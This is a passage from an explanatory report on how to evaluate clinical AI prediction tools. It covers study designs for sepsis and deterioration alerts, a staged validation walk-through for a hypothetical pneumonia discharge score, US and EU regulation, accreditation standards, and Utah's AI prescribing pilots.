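Another approach compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. They are about equally ill, but only those above it set off an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this approach to Epic's deterioration index on four general medicine units. The result provides little evidence about much sicker patients. The study's main outcome also included rapid response calls, so an alert that prompts more calls can look harmful on this measure even if the calls help.

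Comparing wards that receive alerts with wards that don't over the same period helps separate the effect of the alerts from changes over time. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York. For one group, the software created alerts without sending them, so researchers could compare patients whom the model had rated in the same way. But patients were not randomized, and with only four units, a difference in staffing could look like an effect of the alerts.

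Comparing patients by how staff responded to alerts gives much weaker evidence. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted within three hours on alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, than when they did not. The review calls this rare prospective evidence that an alert can improve outcomes. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have responded quickly to patients with obvious, treatable infections and slowly to those with confusing symptoms, who tend to do worse whatever the staff do.

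*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has the same weakness. Of 2,906 ward patients who set off an alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. About 15 of these (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest, compared with 31 (2.07%) of the other 1,497. A patient whose heart stopped 20 minutes after the alert, before anyone could respond, would probably have been counted in the second group. If 10 of the 31 arrests happened that way, excluding those patients would lower the group's rate to 1.4% and remove about two-thirds of the difference.

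### Randomized trials of alerts

Randomization prevents staff choices or timing from determining which patients get an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, covers two randomized studies of sepsis alerts. One randomized emergency patients at a single center and analyzed 598 with sepsis. A warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. This is the most encouraging result among the trials, although the effect of the score cannot be separated from that of the pharmacist.

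The other trial, at a Thai hospital, randomized groups of patients. With a machine-learning alert, 68.4% of 256 patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of 318 without it (P = 0.04). The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the alert (46 versus 50 minutes). A test that treats every patient as independent gives the same P value, but patients in the same group are usually more alike than that test assumes, so the evidence may be weaker than the P value suggests.

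The review also covers two non-randomized sepsis studies that both reported lower mortality, whereas the randomized studies mainly showed faster treatment. Bias in the non-randomized studies could explain the difference, but the randomized trials could also have been too small to detect a drop in deaths. If an alert lowered mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, as the San Diego study suggested, a trial would need about 4,060 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is nearly 14 times as many patients in total as in the 598-patient trial. If 3.3% of patients have sepsis, researchers would have to follow about 246,000 encounters to find that many.

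Both randomized studies also reported results for patients with sepsis, but false alerts mostly affect patients without it. An alert could also change who counts as having sepsis, if it prompts doctors to test and treat milder cases. Comparing all randomized patients, with or without sepsis, avoids both problems.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized by patient | Patients with and without alerts on the same wards | Staff may apply what they learn from alerts to everyone |
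| Randomized by ward | Wards with and without alerts over the same period | Needs many wards, because patients on a ward share staff and habits |
| Stepped rollout | Wards that start using alerts at different, randomly chosen times | Can mistake a general improvement for an effect of the alert |
| Before and after | Earlier and later patients in the same hospital | Anything else that changed |

Randomizing by patient requires the fewest patients, but nurses who see alerts for half of their patients may start watching the other half more closely, which would make a useful alert look less effective. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing caregivers instead, so that only some have access to the model.

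That choice costs statistical power. Let m be the number of patients in each ward and ρ the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. A trial by ward needs more patients than a trial by patient, by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If a trial randomizes ten wards of 200 patients each, and the correlation between outcomes within a ward (ρ) is only 0.02, the design effect is about 5, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 400 patients randomized individually.

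A stepped rollout eventually gives the alert to every ward, which makes it easier to persuade a hospital to take part. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) planned such a trial in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is the protocol for another, which will test cardiac arrest alerts at several South Korean hospitals. Its research team includes staff of the technology company VUNO.

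The analysis has to account for changes over time. Suppose four wards adopt a useless alert, one ward per period from the second of five periods, while general improvements in care lower the death rate on every ward from 10% to 8%, by half a percentage point per period. More wards use the alert in the later periods, when fewer patients die anyway. Across all periods, the average death rate would be 8.5% with the alert and 9.5% without it. Comparing wards within each period would correctly show no difference.

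A hospital group that plans a gradual launch can get this kind of evidence cheaply. RWJBarnabas started with one hospital, added three and then extended the alerts to the rest. If it had chosen the order at random and spaced out the start dates, it could have used the hospitals still waiting to measure how much mortality was falling without the alerts.

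## Checks and rules before an output changes care

A hospital can find many of a model's faults before any patient's care depends on it. The checks that need the fewest resources should come first. The table sets out eight stages for a hypothetical score that suggests which pneumonia patients can go home.

| Stage | Question | Who answers | Evidence needed | Finding that stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
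| Intended action | Which decision will change, and for whom? | Emergency doctors and nurses | A written rule linking the score to an action | An existing rule works as well |
| Data history | How did hospitals treat the patients in the records? | Developers, with doctors who worked there | Treatments and outcomes for each group, at home and in the hospital | Almost nobody in some group went home, and the software cannot exclude that group |
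| Label | Does the recorded outcome match the one that matters? | Doctors reading charts | Chart review and death records | Many missed outcomes that nobody can recover |
| Learned relationships | Do the model's effects make medical sense? | Clinicians outside the development team | A readable effect for each feature | A dangerous pattern that nobody can correct |
| Silent test | Does the score work on current patients here? | The hospital's own analysts | Several months of hidden scores | Too many "home" patients needed hospital treatment |
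| Limited use with review | What do staff do with the score? | Treating doctors and a second doctor | Decisions before and after seeing the score | Serious harm that a doctor working alone would have avoided |
| Outcome study | Do patients do at least as well? | A statistician with no stake in the product | A randomized comparison | More harm than the limit agreed beforehand |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Is the score still safe? | A named person who can switch it off | Regular counts of bad outcomes | Too many bad outcomes in one period |

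### A discharge score, stage by stage

Suppose five hospitals see 2,000 adults with pneumonia a year in their emergency departments. Their developers fit an additive model to 12,000 past patients, of whom 7,000 stayed in the hospital and 5,000 went home, to predict the risk of death or intensive care within 30 days. When the risk is below 2%, the screen displays a suggestion to treat the patient at home with antibiotic tablets and a nurse's call the next day. The Pneumonia Severity Index already identifies low-risk patients and is free, so the developers compare the two on records not used to fit the model. The project continues only because the new score identifies more low-risk patients than the index.

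The data history shows that of 400 patients with asthma, 388 stayed in the hospital and 12 went home. Even if none of the 12 came to harm, the true risk of harm at home could be as high as 22%. The hospitals therefore program the software to give no score to anyone with asthma.

The outcome label also needs correcting. The hospitals' own charts show 60 deaths or intensive care stays among the 5,000 patients who went home. State death records and charts from neighboring hospitals add 30 more, which raises the rate from 1.2% to 1.8%. Without those records, the model would have been trained with a third of these outcomes labeled as successes.

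Three emergency doctors who did not help build the model then read its 30 curves, which takes about an hour and a half. They see that chronic lung disease and a missing blood urea result each lower the predicted risk. They add lung disease to the list of exclusions and have the software set to show a score only once a urea result is available.

In the silent test, the software scores 1,000 new patients over six months and rates 500 as safe to send home. Doctors, who cannot see the scores, admit 180 of the 500. Because hospital care could have affected whether those 180 survived, two doctors review their charts instead and find that 45 (25%) needed oxygen or intravenous fluids within two days, which is above the 5% at which the hospitals had agreed to stop.

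The cause is the oxygen reading. Nurses often start oxygen before anyone records the level, so a patient on a mask can have a reading that makes the model score them as healthy. The developers retrain the model on readings taken before treatment and repeat the silent test on another 1,000 patients. In the repeat test, 380 patients are scored as fit to go home. Doctors admit 100 of them, and 3 of those 100 need hospital treatment. The model passes, although with only 100 patients the true share needing treatment could be over 8%.

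During limited use, each doctor records a decision before seeing the score. If the doctor would admit the patient but the score favors discharge, a second doctor must agree before the patient leaves. Such disagreements arise about 200 times a year, so it takes at least six months to send 100 of these patients home. If none of them dies or needs intensive care, the true risk of either could still be as high as 3%.

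The outcome study is the hardest stage to complete. Suppose 1% of low-score patients have a bad outcome, and the hospitals want an 80% chance of showing that using the score does not raise this rate by more than one percentage point. They need about 1,220 low-score patients whose doctors see the score and as many whose doctors do not. At 760 low-score patients a year, recruiting them would take more than three years. The one-point limit is also loose, because only about a quarter of these patients would get different care if their doctors saw the score. An average rise of one point could therefore mean a rise of nearly four points among the patients sent home because of it. The hospitals would do better to run the study jointly with others and set a stricter limit.

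Monitoring has a similar problem with small numbers. About 190 low-score patients arrive each quarter, and at a 1% risk about two of them will have a bad outcome. If the hospitals switch the score off after five bad outcomes in a quarter, they will do so by chance about once every six years, even if the risk stays at 1%. If the risk doubles, they will take nine months on average to switch it off. Someone should also investigate each bad outcome as it happens, and recheck the score whenever a laboratory method or a treatment changes.

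### Judging one output

A doctor who sees only a single score on the screen cannot repeat these checks but can ask five questions. Suppose the software predicts a risk of 1.5% for a 71-year-old man and suggests treating him at home.

- Does this patient resemble those in the data? He takes drugs to protect a transplanted kidney, and few past patients did.
- What can the model not see? He lives alone, and his daughter says that he was confused this morning.
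- Does the output fit the clinical picture? He is breathing fast and cannot finish a sentence.
- What would acting and not acting cost if the output is wrong? He could die at home, while an unnecessary admission would probably mean a night or two in the hospital.
- Is there a quick independent test? A nurse can walk him down the corridor with an oxygen sensor on his finger.

A test used to check a model's output is independent only if the model has not already used its result. Repeating a blood urea test that the model has used would catch a laboratory error but would give little evidence of whether the model had interpreted the result correctly. Ignoring a correct sepsis alert can be fatal, whereas a bedside examination takes a few minutes.

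### What US regulators require

A US vendor may need permission to sell such a score if the software is legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as test results, must support a health professional's decision without replacing it, and must let the professional review the basis for its recommendation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's nonbinding interpretation of the exemption. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, makes a minor correction to the January 6 version.

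FDA's January revision loosened the rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that FDA previously expected exempt software to offer more than one option. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Some risk scores also qualify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the changes followed complaints that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no basis in the statute.

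FDA still oversees software used for urgent decisions. Software that detects sepsis and alerts staff counts as a device, while software that lists guideline-based treatment options for pneumonia can be exempt. The invented discharge score is harder to classify. It predicts risk over 30 days, and FDA treats a long-range estimate of heart risk more leniently than one for the next 24 hours. But an emergency doctor would act on the score within hours, and software that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient counts as a device. A developer should ask the agency whether the score is a device before any doctor uses it.

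The FDA bases the distinction on automation bias, arguing that people under time pressure cannot consider other information and so rely more on the software. Cooley objects that the agency supports this with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The complaint about the citation is fair, but the experiments with planted errors support the agency's concern about automation bias. There is less evidence that urgency makes this bias worse, and the countdown in the pathology experiment gave mixed results.

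Exempt software must still come with enough information for a clinician to judge it. FDA recommends providing validation results, a notice when an expected input is missing, and a plain description of the training data so that clinicians can tell whether the data represent their patients. In one FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. FDA would regulate it as a device because its developers did not disclose details such as how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.

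These disclosures do not replace testing. If software meets the four conditions, FDA does not review its accuracy before hospitals use it. On January 7, 2026, the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance of January 29 still refers readers to the 2017 guidance.

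### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which covers most software that informs treatment. Developers of such systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, use training data that represent the intended patients, and look for biases in those data. They must also keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it, override its output and recognize automation bias. Hospitals' duties include assigning trained staff to supervise the system and keeping its logs.

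None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, to AI embedded in products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Medical devices would normally follow the later date. But the Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses, so a discharge score for an emergency department could arguably have to comply by the earlier date.

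*The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, by the certification company DQS, describes a separate proposal from the European Commission's health department that would exclude AI medical devices from the high-risk regime unless the Commission later brought them back. Negotiations were still open when DQS wrote about it, before the EU adopted the delay.

### Accreditation and reporting standards

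The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has so far relied on voluntary measures. In September 2025 it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health organizations and technology companies. In *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), it recommends that hospitals ask vendors for data on bias, test each tool on local data and repeat the bias checks regularly. CHAI wants hospitals to interpret these points flexibly to suit their circumstances.

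In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certificate for hospitals that meet standards in five areas, including bias reduction and monitoring. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the certificate does not validate individual AI tools. A certified hospital could still use a sepsis score with a threshold that suits another hospital's patients rather than its own.

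TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for papers that develop or test a prediction model, can help a hospital read the evidence a vendor supplies. Wong and colleagues followed the earlier TRIPOD checklist in their study of Epic's sepsis model. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors should report where the patients came from, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing data and how accurate the model was. They should also describe any treatments the patients received, which is the first place to look for treatment masking. A model can still be dangerous even if the paper reports all of this clearly.

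PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for judging whether a study is sound, with separate questions for building a model and for testing it. The questions fall under four headings: patients and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Reviewers use them to rate the risk of bias and to decide whether the study applies to their own patients and purpose. Reviewers who ask about purpose when assessing the Pittsburgh pneumonia data should notice the difference between inpatients and people whom doctors might send home.

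DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in which clinicians use a tool on real patients. These match the limited-use stage of the invented score. Researchers should report who used the tool, how they were trained, how often they followed its advice, any errors, and any changes to the software during the study. The standard does not require proof that patients do better, because these studies are too small to provide it.

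### Staged review in Utah

A prescribing pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026 has published its rules for reducing human review more openly than most live projects. It treats acne, which is far from critical care, but its stages resemble those a hospital might use. Nolla Health's software analyzes photographs and a questionnaire from adults with mild or moderate acne, then chooses from a short list of creams and gels. Utah waived some of its rules for a year so that the software could issue first prescriptions.

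The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) set out the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every prescription afterward, at least weekly |
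| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews at least 10% each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company must report a severe event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to checking every prescription. The software must also refuse or refer certain patients, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

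These conditions limit the harm from a bad model but give only a rough measure of its quality. If doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 89%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3%. The doctors also see the software's choice before they judge it, so automation bias may raise the rate of agreement. Sampling is an even weaker check. If one prescription in 200 were seriously wrong and the software issued 300 a month, a 10% sample would have only about a 14% chance of including an error in any given month. Reviewing every reported side effect is therefore the more important safeguard at that stage.

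An overall count can hide a risky group. In the state's earlier pilot, Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. Under the original terms, the pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Some of Utah's refill pilots cover about 200 drugs, so 250 prescriptions could average little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications before that group can advance.

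Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review first. It appears to be a device under the FDA's guidance, since it analyzes medical images and gives its output to patients. Utah can waive only its own rules, and its policy office accepts that the FDA keeps its authority.

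The more serious and irreversible a mistake would be, the less willing the Utah office is to test a use. It has kept emergency care, acute care and unstable patients out of the pilots. A hospital that used the same three stages for sepsis treatment would therefore go well beyond what Utah has allowed, and weekly review would come too late for a patient who deteriorates within hours.

### Reporting errors

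A single hospital often has too few bad outcomes to reveal a pattern. If the invented score led a hospital to send home a few patients with an unusual lung condition each year, the hospital might not notice that they did badly, but pooled reports from 50 hospitals could show it. ECRI, an American patient-safety organization, opened its error-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

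Reports of this kind can reveal a new problem but cannot show how common it is, because nobody counts the patients for whom the software worked. Staff also have to suspect the software before they report it, and a missing sepsis alert is harder to notice than a wrong drug suggestion. Hospitals would have to look for missed alerts themselves, for example by checking the software's scores for every patient who died of sepsis.

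### Who tests and who pays

Many hospitals use models that they have not tested on their own patients. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The figures come from hospitals' own answers to a 2023 survey, which did not establish how thorough the tests were. A hospital that compared a few dozen alerts with charts and one that ran a six-month silent test could both have answered yes.

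Most of the cost of local testing appears to fall on the hospital. The FDA expects developers to describe their data and results, but the Joint Commission's guidance leaves local testing to the buyer. Reliable totals are hard to find, and the labor is easy to underestimate. In the two silent tests of the invented score, two doctors each read 280 charts. At 15 minutes a chart, that is 140 hours of doctors' time before any patient could benefit, not counting the analysts' work. Utah puts more of the burden on the companies, which must employ the responsible doctors and either insure themselves or buy malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

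A hospital group can spread the cost of testing a model over many patients, while a small hospital pays nearly as much for the same work. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test models on their own patients' data. Patients at poorer hospitals are therefore more likely to have their care guided by a score that nobody has checked on people like them.
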